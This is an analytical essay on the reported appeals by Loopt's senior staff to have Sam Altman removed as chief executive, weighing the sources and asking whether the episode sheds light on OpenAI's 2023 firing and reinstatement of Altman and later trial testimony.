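# The Loopt staff appeals to remove Sam Altman and their use in judging OpenAI's governance

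## Loopt, its investors and the OpenAI crisis that revived the story

Loopt was a Californian startup whose mobile-phone app showed users where their friends were. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, co-founded it in 2005 as a 19-year-old Stanford student and ran it until its sale in 2012. The business was a disappointment, and few people had reason to think about it again until 24 December 2023, when The Wall Street Journal published *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*. According to the article, a group of senior Loopt employees had twice urged the board to fire Altman, and the board had kept him.

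The two Loopt appeals drew attention largely because OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and taken him back within days. People who thought the directors had been right about him saw Loopt as an earlier case of the same complaint. It is harder to judge whether the comparison holds. That depends first on what sort of company Loopt was and who had the power to decide Altman's future there.

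### From flip phones to Green Dot

According to the Journal, Altman held up a flip phone at a campus event for entrepreneurs in 2005 and told the audience that every mobile phone would soon have GPS. He asked anyone interested to help him find a use for it. He and his co-founders, among them Nick Sivo and Alok Deshpande, settled on a map showing users where their friends were, which Altman later pitched as a remedy for loneliness.

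Loopt quickly attracted investors. Y Combinator, a new incubator that gave young companies advice and a little cash in return for shares, took it into its first group, alongside Reddit. Patrick Chung, who had just joined the venture-capital firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA), was judging a competition where Altman presented. NEA and Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's leading venture firms, then jointly offered the team $5 million, and Altman dropped out of Stanford.

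Reports from the time disagree about the size of that first round. Government Technology, in 2006, and InternetNews' *Sprint*, in 2007, both give $5 million, while VentureBeat gives $8 million. The lower figure is better supported. The date is also slightly uncertain. NEA lists 2005 as the year it first invested, but Government Technology reports that Loopt received the $5 million in 2006. The investors may simply have committed in one year and the money or the news arrived in the next. Sources also give two figures for the second round, in 2007, $8.25 million and $12 million. VentureBeat explains that Loopt had planned to raise $12 million and, according to a regulatory filing, had so far drawn $8.25 million of it. NEA and Sequoia both invested again.

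Loopt's app for finding friends was useful only to people whose friends also had it, and in 2006 there was no app store to distribute it. Carriers largely controlled what ran on their phones, so Loopt had to win over each carrier separately. Loopt had 17 employees when it launched on its first, Boost Mobile, a Sprint Nextel brand with 3.8 million customers, most of them under 25. InternetNews, writing only a few months later, dates the launch to November 2006 and reports that Loopt gained more than 100,000 customers in its first three months, though some later accounts date the launch to September. Sprint began offering Loopt in 2007 for $2.99 a month plus data charges, and Verizon followed in 2008.

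The iPhone then let developers reach users directly, which helped both Loopt and its competitors. Loopt released an iPhone app in July 2008 and was soon criticized because the app had sent text-message invitations to people in users' address books, seemingly without the users' knowledge. Loopt blamed a confusing interface and released a corrected version within about a week.

In an interview with The Next Web, *Loopt CEO Sam Altman sees new advertising possibilities for location* (2010), Altman claimed that Loopt had more than 3 million users and was growing by well over 15% a month. At 15% a month, it would have had about 75 million users when it was sold 23 months later. It had about 5 million, according to PocketGamer.biz, compared with 10 million for Foursquare, a rival that let people "check in" at bars and shops. Even 5 million probably overstates how many people used Loopt, because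 such totals tend to include everyone who ever signed up. A headline from the day after the sale was announced put daily active users at 500. If that was roughly right, hardly anyone still used Loopt. MIT Technology Review's *Money for the Masses* (2012) called the user base "relatively modest".

Green Dot, an odd buyer for Loopt, sold prepaid debit cards, often to people without bank accounts. It announced on 9 March 2012 that it would pay $43.4 million in cash for the company (Green Dot, 2012). It wanted Loopt's patents and mobile programmers, and had little use for the friend map. Ohanian (2012) wrote in *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M* that Loopt's products would shut down and its 30 employees would become Green Dot's mobile development team in Silicon Valley. Green Dot announced on 4 April that it had completed the purchase.

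Loopt's shareholders received less than the headline price. About $9.8 million of it was set aside to keep key employees from leaving after the takeover, which left roughly $33.6 million for the shareholders. The company had raised more than $30 million. Venture-capital firms rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, so for them, getting their money back after seven years is a mild failure. Altman also saw the sale as a failure. Hagy (2023), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*, reports that he made $5 million from it and quotes him as saying, "failure when you're trying to prove something really, really sucks."

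Loopt's investors seem to have helped it find a buyer. According to the Journal, the company had struggled to find one until Michael Moritz, who led Sequoia and personally advised Altman, helped engineer the deal. Sequoia had also invested in the buyer, Green Dot.

### Who could remove Altman

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee it. The board hires a chief executive to run the business day to day, sets the chief executive's pay, and approves the largest decisions, such as a new round of funding or a sale of the company. It can also dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary American company, this normally takes only a majority vote of the directors, who don't need to prove misconduct. They may simply doubt the chief executive's judgement or feel that the company has outgrown its founder. The board may owe the departing executive severance pay, and it must find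 a replacement, which can be the bigger obstacle in a small startup.

Founders often have some protection against dismissal, such as a board seat or enough voting shares to choose some of the other directors. A board can also take milder steps, such as coaching the founder or bringing in an experienced manager to take over part of the work. Loopt had experienced managers around Altman, with Mark Jacobstein as chief operating officer and Steve Boom joining as president in August 2010.

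A venture firm that leads a startup's funding round usually requires a board seat as a condition of investing. Xconomy's *Glympse Raises $7.5M* describes a typical case, in which partners from the two firms that led a round for Glympse, another location-sharing startup, joined its board as part of the financing. A private company publishes no accounts, so a seat is the surest way for an investor to know how the business is doing. The investor also cannot easily sell out when things go badly, as a holder of listed shares can, so it relies on having a say in how the company is run, and above all in who runs it. Founders benefit too, since a well-connected director can help with recruitment, with the next round or, as Loopt's backers showed, with finding a buyer.

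A director from a venture firm has two loyalties. The director has a legal duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, but also works for a fund that wants to make many times its investment and hopes the next promising founder will choose it too. Employees of a company like this have no vote on the board. If they want the chief executive removed, they can appeal to the directors or threaten to leave.

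Greg McAdoo, a partner at Sequoia, and Mike Ramsay, a founder of the early digital video recorder company TiVo, sat on Loopt's board. Ramsay may have held NEA's seat. Zonebourse, a French financial-data site, lists him with both Loopt and NEA's management company, but those affiliations don't establish whom he represented on the board, or when. It is unclear who else had a vote at the time of the appeals, or how the directors divided, if they did.

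Sequoia's other ties to Altman are better documented. McAdoo also led its investment in Y Combinator at around that time, and Altman had quickly become a favourite of Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder. While still running Loopt, Altman worked as a scout for Sequoia, pointing it towards promising companies, and helped it make its first investment in Stripe, a payments firm that became one of the most valuable startups in the United States. Moritz was advising him personally. None of this is improper, or even unusual in Silicon Valley, where the same few people are often one another's investors, advisers and customers. But by the end Sequoia had reasons to value Altman that were unrelated to how well he managed Loopt. The Journal does not date the appeals precisely enough to show which of these ties already existed when the staff went to the board.

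### Five days in November

OpenAI, by contrast, had started as a nonprofit, whose directors still controlled it, including the business it had since built. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman. In a statement partly reproduced in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), they said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered it in doing its job. The statement gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and resigned in solidarity.

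By Saturday, Oreskovic noted, the press was reporting that investors hoped to join Microsoft in pressuring the directors with threats to sue and to withhold the computing power OpenAI needed to operate. The board agreed in principle to resign, then hesitated. On Sunday Altman and Brockman returned to the company's headquarters for talks. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023), in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was leading the negotiations between the factions, and that Murati herself was among the executives who wanted Altman reinstated and the directors gone. Altman was willing to return but wanted changes to the board, and the talks stalled over that demand.

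The directors then appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as the second interim chief executive, while Microsoft offered Altman a job. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and over 95%, by the company's own later figure, signed an open letter calling for Altman's return and the board's resignation. An offer of work at Microsoft made their threat much more believable than such threats usually are. On 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. The board's two new members hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened, including Altman's performance as chief executive and the old board's reasons for firing him.

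### Why reporters went back to Loopt

Altman's return settled who ran OpenAI but did not resolve the original accusation against him. The directors had said publicly that he was not candid but had declined to say about what. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's financial or safety practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Chang and colleagues pointed to a long-running dispute inside the company over how fast to turn research into products, given some directors' worries about safety. These explanations are compatible, but a reader in late November could not tell which mattered most.

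The statement's wording also led reporters to look into Altman's past. It accused him of being less than *consistently* candid, which describes a habit more than any single act, and people who had worked with him for years could speak to a habit even if they knew nothing about OpenAI's boardroom. His return raised the question of how a chief executive whom the board had fired on a Friday was in a stronger position than the board by the following Wednesday.

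The first retrospectives contained little about either matter. Hagy's profile in Fortune, published on 21 November while the outcome was still undecided, describes Loopt as a business that failed to take off and doesn't mention unhappy staff. Its tone is closer to that of Graham, who wrote in 2008 that if you dropped Altman on an island of cannibals, he would be king within five years.

A month later the Journal had interviewed dozens of people, including executives, investors, Altman's friends, and current and former employees, and presented the OpenAI crisis as the latest instance of a "pattern in his career". By the Journal's account, Altman had lost the confidence of senior colleagues at all three organisations he had led: Loopt, then Y Combinator, whose leaders asked him to resign as president in 2019, then OpenAI. Each time, it said, powerful friends had helped him come out ahead. The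 article is at least as much about those friends as about the complaints, and it includes Sequoia both as Loopt's backer and later as an investor in OpenAI.

The reporters set out a month after OpenAI fired Sam Altman to learn whether anything similar had happened before, so they were more likely to find the quarrels in his career than the years when nothing went wrong. That is no reason to disbelieve what they found, but it matters when judging whether the disputes form a "pattern". They were also asking people to remember disputes at Loopt more than eleven years after the company had closed, and most of those who described the appeals did so anonymously.

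## What senior staff reportedly told Loopt's board

*Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*, a long article in the Journal, devotes about 160 words to the Loopt appeals, not counting what people later said about them. Near the top, it says that a group of senior employees "twice urged board members to fire him as CEO" over behaviour they called deceptive and chaotic. A few more sentences much further down explain their complaints. People have since relied a good deal on this account, so its exact wording matters.

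### Side projects and paper cuts

A few years after Loopt's launch, some executives became frustrated with how Altman ran the company, according to the Journal. One complaint was that he pursued side projects, and once moved engineers onto a gay dating app at the expense of Loopt's main work. Loopt was so small that people would have noticed the loss of even two or three engineers. The Journal doesn't report that anyone took this complaint to the directors, though the word "chaotic" suggests that they heard something similar.

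The executives complained to the board about Altman's honesty. They told directors that he at times "failed to tell the truth", sometimes about matters so minor that one person compared them to paper cuts. A director might reasonably have wondered why anyone wanted to fire a founder over such things, but a manager who has caught the chief executive misstating trivial matters has reason to doubt what he says about important ones.

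The word "sometimes" implies that other untruths were more serious, but the article gives no example of either kind. Readers can't tell whether the alleged untruths were about, for example, deadlines, money or who had agreed to what, or whether Altman told them to staff, customers or directors. This is the most important gap in the account, because startup founders routinely talk about what they hope to build as though it nearly exists, and colleagues can disagree in good faith about when that becomes lying.

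At one point the executives threatened to leave unless the board removed Altman. The Journal doesn't link the threat to a particular appeal or report whether anyone carried it out. The board backed Altman, with support from investors at Sequoia, and he stayed in charge until the sale in 2012.

The article gives no reasons for the directors' decision and doesn't establish that they ever voted. Urging board members to fire someone could mean a formal presentation to the full board or a few private conversations with one or two directors. Steve Boom's appointment as president may have been part of the directors' response, but that is a guess, and the Journal doesn't link the two.

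### Responses from Altman and people who knew him at Loopt

The Journal quotes only one member of Loopt's management by name on Altman's honesty, chief operating officer Mark Jacobstein. He said that when Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". Jacobstein called this an extraordinary trait for very ambitious entrepreneurs, and added that it "may or may not lead one to stretch", which can make people uncomfortable.

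Jacobstein was well placed to know, and his remark makes the complaints more believable. It doesn't confirm the appeals, since he doesn't mention joining or hearing of one in the quoted words. He also described a man who convinces himself that what he says is true, rather than one who knowingly says something false. Colleagues who plan their work around a false statement are equally badly off in both cases, but the anonymous sources used the word "deceptive", which usually implies intent.

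Patrick Chung, the investor who had noticed Altman at the student competition, offered only praise. He told the Journal that he still saw Altman as he had when Altman was 19, as "an intensely focused and brilliant person". Chung formed that impression before there was a company to manage, and it concerns talent and drive, so the executives who went to the board could have agreed with it.

People familiar with Altman's thinking told the Journal that he doesn't recall employee complaints beyond the normal annual review of the chief executive. That is weaker than a denial, and both sides could be describing the same events. In such a review, directors often ask senior staff in confidence how the chief executive is doing and then give him a summary. Executives could have used the review to tell directors that Altman had to go, and Altman could have received a softened version without names. A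 threat to walk out is harder to mistake for routine feedback, but directors who had already decided to keep him may have seen no point in telling him about it.

In May 2026 Altman was asked a much broader question under oath, whether he was completely trustworthy. The question came from Steven Molo, the lawyer for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had sued Altman and the company. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman replied "I think so", and after further questions said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo then listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. All four knew him from OpenAI, so the exchange adds little about Loopt. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

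### Hagey's biography and its reviewers

The other main account is Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), which draws on more than two hundred interviews and was written with Altman's cooperation. Hagey is a Journal reporter, not the Hagy who profiled Altman for Fortune.

Reviews of Hagey's *The Optimist* give noticeably different versions of the Loopt story. *Book Review*, from the AI publication Transformer, quotes Hagey directly. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* and Publishers Weekly's review summarise her account.

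| Account | Who went to the board | What they wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal | A group of senior employees, whom the article elsewhere calls senior executives | Altman's dismissal, on two occasions | Deceptive and chaotic behaviour |
| Transformer, quoting Hagey | "Much of the senior management"; later "a dozen of the company's senior leaders" | At first unstated; later, a new chief executive | Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true" |
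| The Economist, citing Hagey | Altman's colleagues | Altman's dismissal, on two occasions | He pursued his own ideas without informing them |
| Publishers Weekly, summarising Hagey | Unstated | Altman's removal, which he "narrowly avoided" | An allegation about a competitor's code in 2009 |

A dozen is a surprisingly large number for a company of Loopt's size. Loopt had 17 employees in late 2006 and 30 when Green Dot bought it. It may have been bigger in between, but a dozen people would still have been a substantial part of the company, and few startups that small have twelve executives. The "senior leaders" probably included some engineers and middle managers, which would also explain why the Journal calls the group "employees" in one place and "executives" in another. If the number is right, the second appeal had much broader support than one or two people with a grudge.

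The accounts also differ over whether the staff asked for Altman's removal once or twice. As Transformer quotes Hagey, the first group complained about untruths and only the later group called for a replacement. The Journal and The Economist both count two attempts to have him fired. The difference may come only from the reviewer's choice of quotations. It could also be real, because telling a board that the chief executive can't be believed is close to asking for his removal, and could be counted as a request. The evidence for one explicit request is still better than the evidence for two.

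The versions are easier to reconcile on the reasons for the appeals. The Economist's explanation, that Altman pursued his own ideas without informing colleagues, closely resembles the complaint about side projects reported in the Journal. An executive who discovered that engineers had gone to work on a dating app might have called it disorganised, secretive or dishonest, depending on what Altman had told him beforehand. These are different faults, because a founder in his early twenties who starts things without telling anyone is managing badly but hasn't necessarily said anything false. The Economist's account goes beyond poor communication, however, noting that Hagey and Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* came out on the same day as Hagey's, both recount the Loopt colleagues' concerns about Altman's trustworthiness.

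Unlike the other accounts, a one-paragraph review in Publishers Weekly says Altman nearly lost his job over allegations that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code in 2009. Reverse-engineering a program, which means taking the finished product apart to work out how it functions, is often lawful. Whether it was illegal in this case would depend largely on what the people involved copied and what agreements they had signed. The review doesn't name the competitor or the accuser, or make clear who the former colleagues were.

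The Journal's article doesn't mention such an episode, though its reporters had good reason to include it if they knew of it. The reviews in Transformer and The Economist don't mention it either. Hagey may have learned of it only after December 2023, or the Publishers Weekly reviewer may have combined two separate episodes in one sentence. It remains an allegation, and a single line in a short review is weak evidence of why the staff went to the board.

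### When the appeals took place

Neither appeal has a firm date. The Journal places the executives' frustration "a few years after the company's launch", which suggests about 2008 if the launch means Loopt's founding in 2005, or 2009 to 2010 if it means the first product in late 2006. Publishers Weekly dates the alleged copying to 2009, which would fit, but the attempt to remove Altman could have come later. The dating app is weak evidence for a date after the iPhone opened to outside developers in 2008, when such a project would have made more sense.

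At least one appeal probably took place between 2008 and 2010, when Altman was in his early or middle twenties. The time between the two appeals is unknown. If it was a few weeks, the second may have continued the same dispute after an unsatisfactory answer to the first, but a gap of a year or two would mean that a group of senior staff lost confidence in Altman again after the board had given him time to improve.

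### How much weight the accounts can bear

The story appears in many places, which makes it look better supported than it is. The Indian newspaper Mint, for instance, ran the Journal's article two days later as *Altman's knack for dodging bullets* (Seetharaman, 2023). Hagey was one of Deepa Seetharaman's co-authors on the original, so the two main accounts, the article and Hagey's book, share a reporter and quite possibly sources. The three reviews show what the book contains but provide no independent evidence about Loopt.

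Hao's book could be an independent source on Loopt. Transformer's review found that it corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book, and Hao did not have Hagey's access to Altman. But most of the overlap the review describes concerns OpenAI. Hao's account of Loopt is independent only if she found and interviewed former staff herself, rather than repeating what the Journal reported.

Shared authorship has some benefit, because Hagey had more than a year after the article to find out if it was wrong, and many more people to ask, including Altman and his friends and family. She also doesn't seem to have been hostile to him. The Economist thought she explained away some of his behaviour as an aversion to conflict, and Transformer thought she was sometimes too quick to give him the last word. That makes her report that a dozen senior people wanted him gone more believable than it would be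 from a hostile biographer.

The anonymity of the sources is a more serious problem. "People familiar with the matter" can mean executives who made the appeals, directors who heard them, or colleagues who learned of them afterwards, and readers aren't told which. Former employees had an obvious reason to withhold their names, because Altman now has so much influence over who gets funded and hired in Silicon Valley. But without names, readers can't judge whether an account was influenced by a personal quarrel or by disappointment over a company that made little money for anyone.

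Even after thirteen to fifteen years, people tend to remember asking a board to fire their boss, and they would certainly remember threatening to resign over it. They are less reliable on how many colleagues joined in, which complaint came first and exactly what they said. The OpenAI directors' statement may also have coloured their memories. A former colleague who had just read it could easily have come to believe, sincerely, that a lack of candour was what had bothered him at Loopt.

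Loopt was a private company, and no board minutes are public. Green Dot presumably acquired whatever records existed. Even the minutes might not show what staff told the board, because minutes usually record decisions and omit most of the argument, and they would not include a private conversation with a director. A letter from the executives or an email between directors would be far more useful.

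Despite these weaknesses, senior people at Loopt very likely complained to directors about Altman's truthfulness. The Journal and Hagey both report this, Jacobstein's remark fits it, and Altman's reported recollection is consistent with complaints of some kind. A group also probably asked the board to replace him at least once. The second request is somewhat less certain, and the Journal's article is the only source for the exit threat and the dating app.

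It is much harder to say whether the complaints were justified. The directors were far better placed to judge, since they could ask for examples and put them to Altman. Their decision to keep him doesn't show that they thought the executives were wrong, because they may have believed the complaints and still preferred him to any replacement they could find.

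## Does Loopt tell us anything about Altman at OpenAI?

People who bring up the Loopt appeals usually have OpenAI in mind, and they argue from precedent. If senior colleagues at Altman's first company told its directors that they couldn't believe him, and senior colleagues at OpenAI later told that company's directors much the same, then perhaps the directors who fired him in 2023 judged him correctly.

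*Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* implies a link between Loopt and OpenAI by presenting Loopt as the start of a "pattern". Transformer's reviewer is more direct, writing that Hagey's book shows "how Altman always was the man he is today". Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lawyer, made the argument in court in May 2026. According to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026), Molo told Altman on the stand that Loopt colleagues had twice tried to get rid of him for "deceptive behavior". He listed so many accusations from Altman's career that the judge eventually told him he had made his point and could stop. Hagey takes a milder view, regarding the charge of deception as a typical complaint about people with a salesman's skills.

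American courts are wary of arguments like this. In general, lawyers can't use someone's past conduct to prove that the person did the same thing again, partly because jurors tend to give it too much weight. They have more freedom to attack a witness's truthfulness, and Molo was asking whether the jury should believe Altman's testimony. Using Loopt to judge whether Altman should run OpenAI requires much more. All of the following would have to be true:

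1. Senior staff at Loopt complained to the board about Altman's honesty and asked it to replace him.
2. Their complaints resemble those that his colleagues made at OpenAI.
3. The two groups reached their views independently.
4. People who behave this way in their twenties tend to behave the same way fifteen years later.
5. The behaviour makes someone less fit to run OpenAI.

There is fairly good evidence that the Loopt staff complained and asked at least once for a new chief executive. But the argument also depends on their complaints being broadly right, and nobody outside the company has been able to check. A dozen senior people are unlikely to have risked their jobs over complaints they did not believe, but they could still have mistaken optimism or disorganisation for deceit.

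### What Sutskever and Murati complained about

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, recommended to some of his fellow directors in early October 2023 that they fire Altman. He cited roughly 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives, according to the Journal. At the board's request, he also compiled his evidence in a 52-page document. In his testimony in the Musk trial, he confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

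Sutskever had a personal grievance too. Altman had just promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to director of research, and Sutskever told the board that this was typical of how Altman promised the same responsibilities to two people. Hurt pride over the promotion can't fully explain his complaints, though, because he testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote.

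Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, described similar behaviour. She was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said he was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her.

Murati's most specific example concerns a safety check. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release, and Altman allegedly told her that the legal department had said one model could skip the review. *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* (Al-Sibai) summarises Hagey's account that Murati checked with the lawyer, who said he had never told Altman that. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati later answered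 "no" when asked under oath in the Musk case whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. Hagey also describes Altman bringing a human-resources representative to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board.

Much of this resembles accounts of Loopt. Executives at both companies said that Altman told them things that weren't true, and some at each reportedly considered leaving because of him. The wording is also similar. The Loopt staff complained of "deceptive and chaotic" behaviour, and Sutskever, in a passage of Hagey's book that Transformer quotes, "felt that Altman was dishonest and causing chaos". This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hagey co-wrote the article containing the first phrase and wrote the second. Murati, however, used the phrase "creating chaos" herself.

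The details are less alike. No one has reported that Altman set Loopt's executives against one another, misreported a safety decision or kept things from Loopt's directors, which were central allegations at OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, testified that the board's concerns were about his honesty and candour and his "resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). The known complaints from Loopt are about side projects and untruths, some of them tiny. "He said things that weren't true" describes both cases, but it is broad enough to also describe a founder who told his engineers that a deal with a phone carrier was nearly done when it wasn't.

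Transformer's reviewer sees another parallel in lobbying. Loopt itself raised the privacy dangers of location tracking and offered to help lawmakers decide on rules, much as OpenAI later did with AI. Altman may well have reused a method that worked, but the method isn't dishonest, and plenty of companies use it. Parallels like this are easy to find between any two companies with the same founder.

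According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Molo also raised a more specific allegation at the trial, by then nearly 15 years old, that Altman had lied about how many people used Loopt each day. Such a lie would be serious, since investors and buyers value an app largely by its users. But a lawyer's question isn't evidence, and it is unclear who first made the accusation. The accusation also seems to date from 2011 or 2012, probably too late to have been part of what the staff first told the board.

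### The departure from Y Combinator

Altman became president of Y Combinator, one of Loopt's first backers, in 2014. By early 2018 he was rarely at its headquarters and was spending more of his time at OpenAI, then a small research nonprofit, according to the Journal. He had also barred other partners from running their own investment funds while keeping his own, Hydrazine. The partners began to lose faith in him, and the firm's leaders asked him to resign. He left as president in March 2019.

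Paul Graham disputes that Altman was fired from Y Combinator. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he told the Journal, referring to his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston. He said the word was wrong anyway because Altman "agreed immediately". Livingston said Graham was correct. This isn't much of an objection, since someone who agrees to leave when asked has still lost the job. Graham later gave a better one, saying that they had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. If so, the dispute was mostly about Altman trying to do two demanding jobs. That resembles the Loopt complaint about side projects, but it is weak evidence of dishonesty.

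The way he left is more relevant. Altman proposed becoming chairman instead of president and published a post on the firm's website announcing the change. The partners had never agreed to it, and the announcement later disappeared from the post. Most accusations against Altman rest on someone's memory of a conversation, but this was a public statement about an arrangement that didn't exist. He may have thought the partners would agree, or that they already had. Either would fit Mark Jacobstein's description of him at Loopt as a man who convinces himself of things.

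Graham's decision to hire Altman counts against the argument from precedent. Graham had known him since Loopt's earliest days, and in Y Combinator's *Sam Altman for President* he called him "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent". He wrote that he had started trying to recruit Altman in 2012, the year Loopt was sold. Graham would hardly have tried to recruit him if seven years of watching Loopt had convinced him that Altman was a liar.

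But Graham was an investor and mentor, and may not have known about the appeals. Investors see a founder at his most persuasive, and they don't have to plan their work around what he tells them. The people who complained about Altman mostly worked under or alongside him, while his best-known defenders had mostly invested in or advised him. The exception is OpenAI's staff, nearly all of whom wanted him back.

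### Who had talked to whom

Accusations of lying carry much more weight when the accusers haven't compared notes, and the Loopt staff and the OpenAI executives apparently hadn't. They worked at different companies more than a decade apart, and Sutskever and Murati took their concerns to directors before the Journal's article appeared, so they can't have got the idea from it.

Influence in the other direction is more likely. The OpenAI directors' statement may have affected what former Loopt employees told reporters, but it can't have affected what the employees did in about 2009.

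The OpenAI witnesses are much less independent of one another. Molo listed four in court: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Sutskever's examples relied largely on screenshots from Murati's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Toner and McCauley then heard from both Sutskever and Murati.

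The directors did have some evidence of their own. The Journal reports that Altman left one director with the false impression that another wanted Toner off the board. Still, the four witnesses' testimony is closer to one detailed account than to four separate ones. The screenshots partly make up for this, because a message shows what its author wrote no matter who saved it.

Some of the witnesses also have reasons to be biased. Murati now runs a competing AI company. She and Sutskever both supported Altman's return in 2023, which seems odd if they believed what they had told the board. According to Fortune, Sutskever testified that he signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which would be a reason to want Altman back even if every example in the document was accurate. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman disagreed with all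 four witnesses and blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, much as the WilmerHale review had.

### How far a second complaint should change anyone's mind

A made-up case shows why independence matters. Suppose colleagues of a chief executive, Marian Pell, complain that she misleads them. Her directors know that many such complaints come from ordinary friction, so they put the odds that she has a lasting habit of deceiving people at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then they learn that senior staff at her previous company made the same complaint.

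To revise their estimate, the directors multiply the odds by a factor, which is how many times likelier they would be to hear this report if Pell had the habit than if she didn't. If the factor is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. A second report of equal weight, from people at another company who had no contact with the first group, would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second report partly depends on the first, perhaps because the same journalist went looking for it, its factor might be only 1.5, which would make the odds 4.5 to 4, or 53%.

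These numbers are illustrative, and none is an estimate for Altman. The factor of 3 is the hardest to estimate in real life, because it depends on how often staff make such complaints about founders who are basically honest. If 60% of habitual deceivers and 20% of other founders face such complaints, the factor is 3. If 40% of other founders face them, the factor falls to 1.5, and the first report raises the probability that Pell is a habitual deceiver from 20% to only 27%.

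*The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), by the business scholar Noam Wasserman, examined 212 American startups. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter still held the job when their companies went public. About four in five of those who stepped down did so under pressure. Altman ran Loopt for seven years, longer than most founders stay in charge.

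Wasserman counted replacements, however, so his figures leave out founders who, like Altman, survived an attempt to remove them. They also don't separate founders whose staff accused them of lying from those who couldn't manage a bigger company. They do show that pressure on a founder is normal, and that an attempt to remove one is weak evidence of bad character. It could be much rarer for a large group of senior staff to tell the board that the founder is untruthful. If so, the Loopt appeals are more informative than Wasserman's figures suggest.

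We can't get the missing rate from news coverage. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a recent attempt. A month later, the return of Nvidia's co-founder prompted Scripps News to publish a round-up of similar cases, *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026). Reporters cover these disputes because the companies are famous. They rarely hear of one at a startup with 30 employees unless its founder becomes famous later.

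The Loopt appeals came to light this way, which is another reason to give them a lower factor. If OpenAI's board had accused Altman of reckless spending, reporters would have asked his old colleagues about money, and they might well have found something. But Altman had led only three organisations, and reporters found discontent at each, so although they could choose which incidents to describe, they couldn't have left out a company where everything had gone well.

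Graham has suggested that the complaints wouldn't set Altman apart even if they were true. The Ringer reports that, as the Musk trial began, Graham wrote that Altman "is not qualitatively different from other powerful people" in Silicon Valley and that he didn't think Altman was less honest than Musk. The comparison is weak praise, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to replace Altman, because his successor would probably be another powerful person from Silicon Valley.

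### Fifteen years later, in a different job

Altman was in his early or mid-twenties at the time of the appeals and 38 when OpenAI's board dismissed him. Personality is fairly stable in adults, but people tend to become more dependable between those ages. Altman had also gone straight from university to running a company, and a first-time manager may say whatever gets him through a meeting, then learn with experience not to.

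It is fair to reply that Altman doesn't seem to have learned, given the announcement at Y Combinator and the complaints at OpenAI, but that reply depends on the later evidence. Readers who already believe Murati and Sutskever don't need Loopt to show that Altman misled people in 2023, and the rest have only an old complaint that nobody can check and one premature blog post.

The job could also explain why the complaints recur. At both Loopt and OpenAI, Altman had to persuade investors and recruits to believe in something that didn't exist yet. If the work rewards exaggeration, colleagues will make similar complaints about many people who do it well, which is roughly Hagey's view. But some of those who lost patience with Altman were used to people like him. Y Combinator's partners listened to ambitious founders as part of their job, and one who defended him to Hagey still conceded that "sometimes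 he moves so quickly that he breaks trust".

Whether such a habit makes someone unfit depends on what the false statements are about. At Loopt, they mainly harmed colleagues and investors. OpenAI's directors had to rely on their chief executive for much of what they knew about systems that some of them thought could be dangerous, so a false statement about a safety review is serious even if skipping the review was harmless. Thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, says that skipping the review was "not crazy" but objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer's advice.

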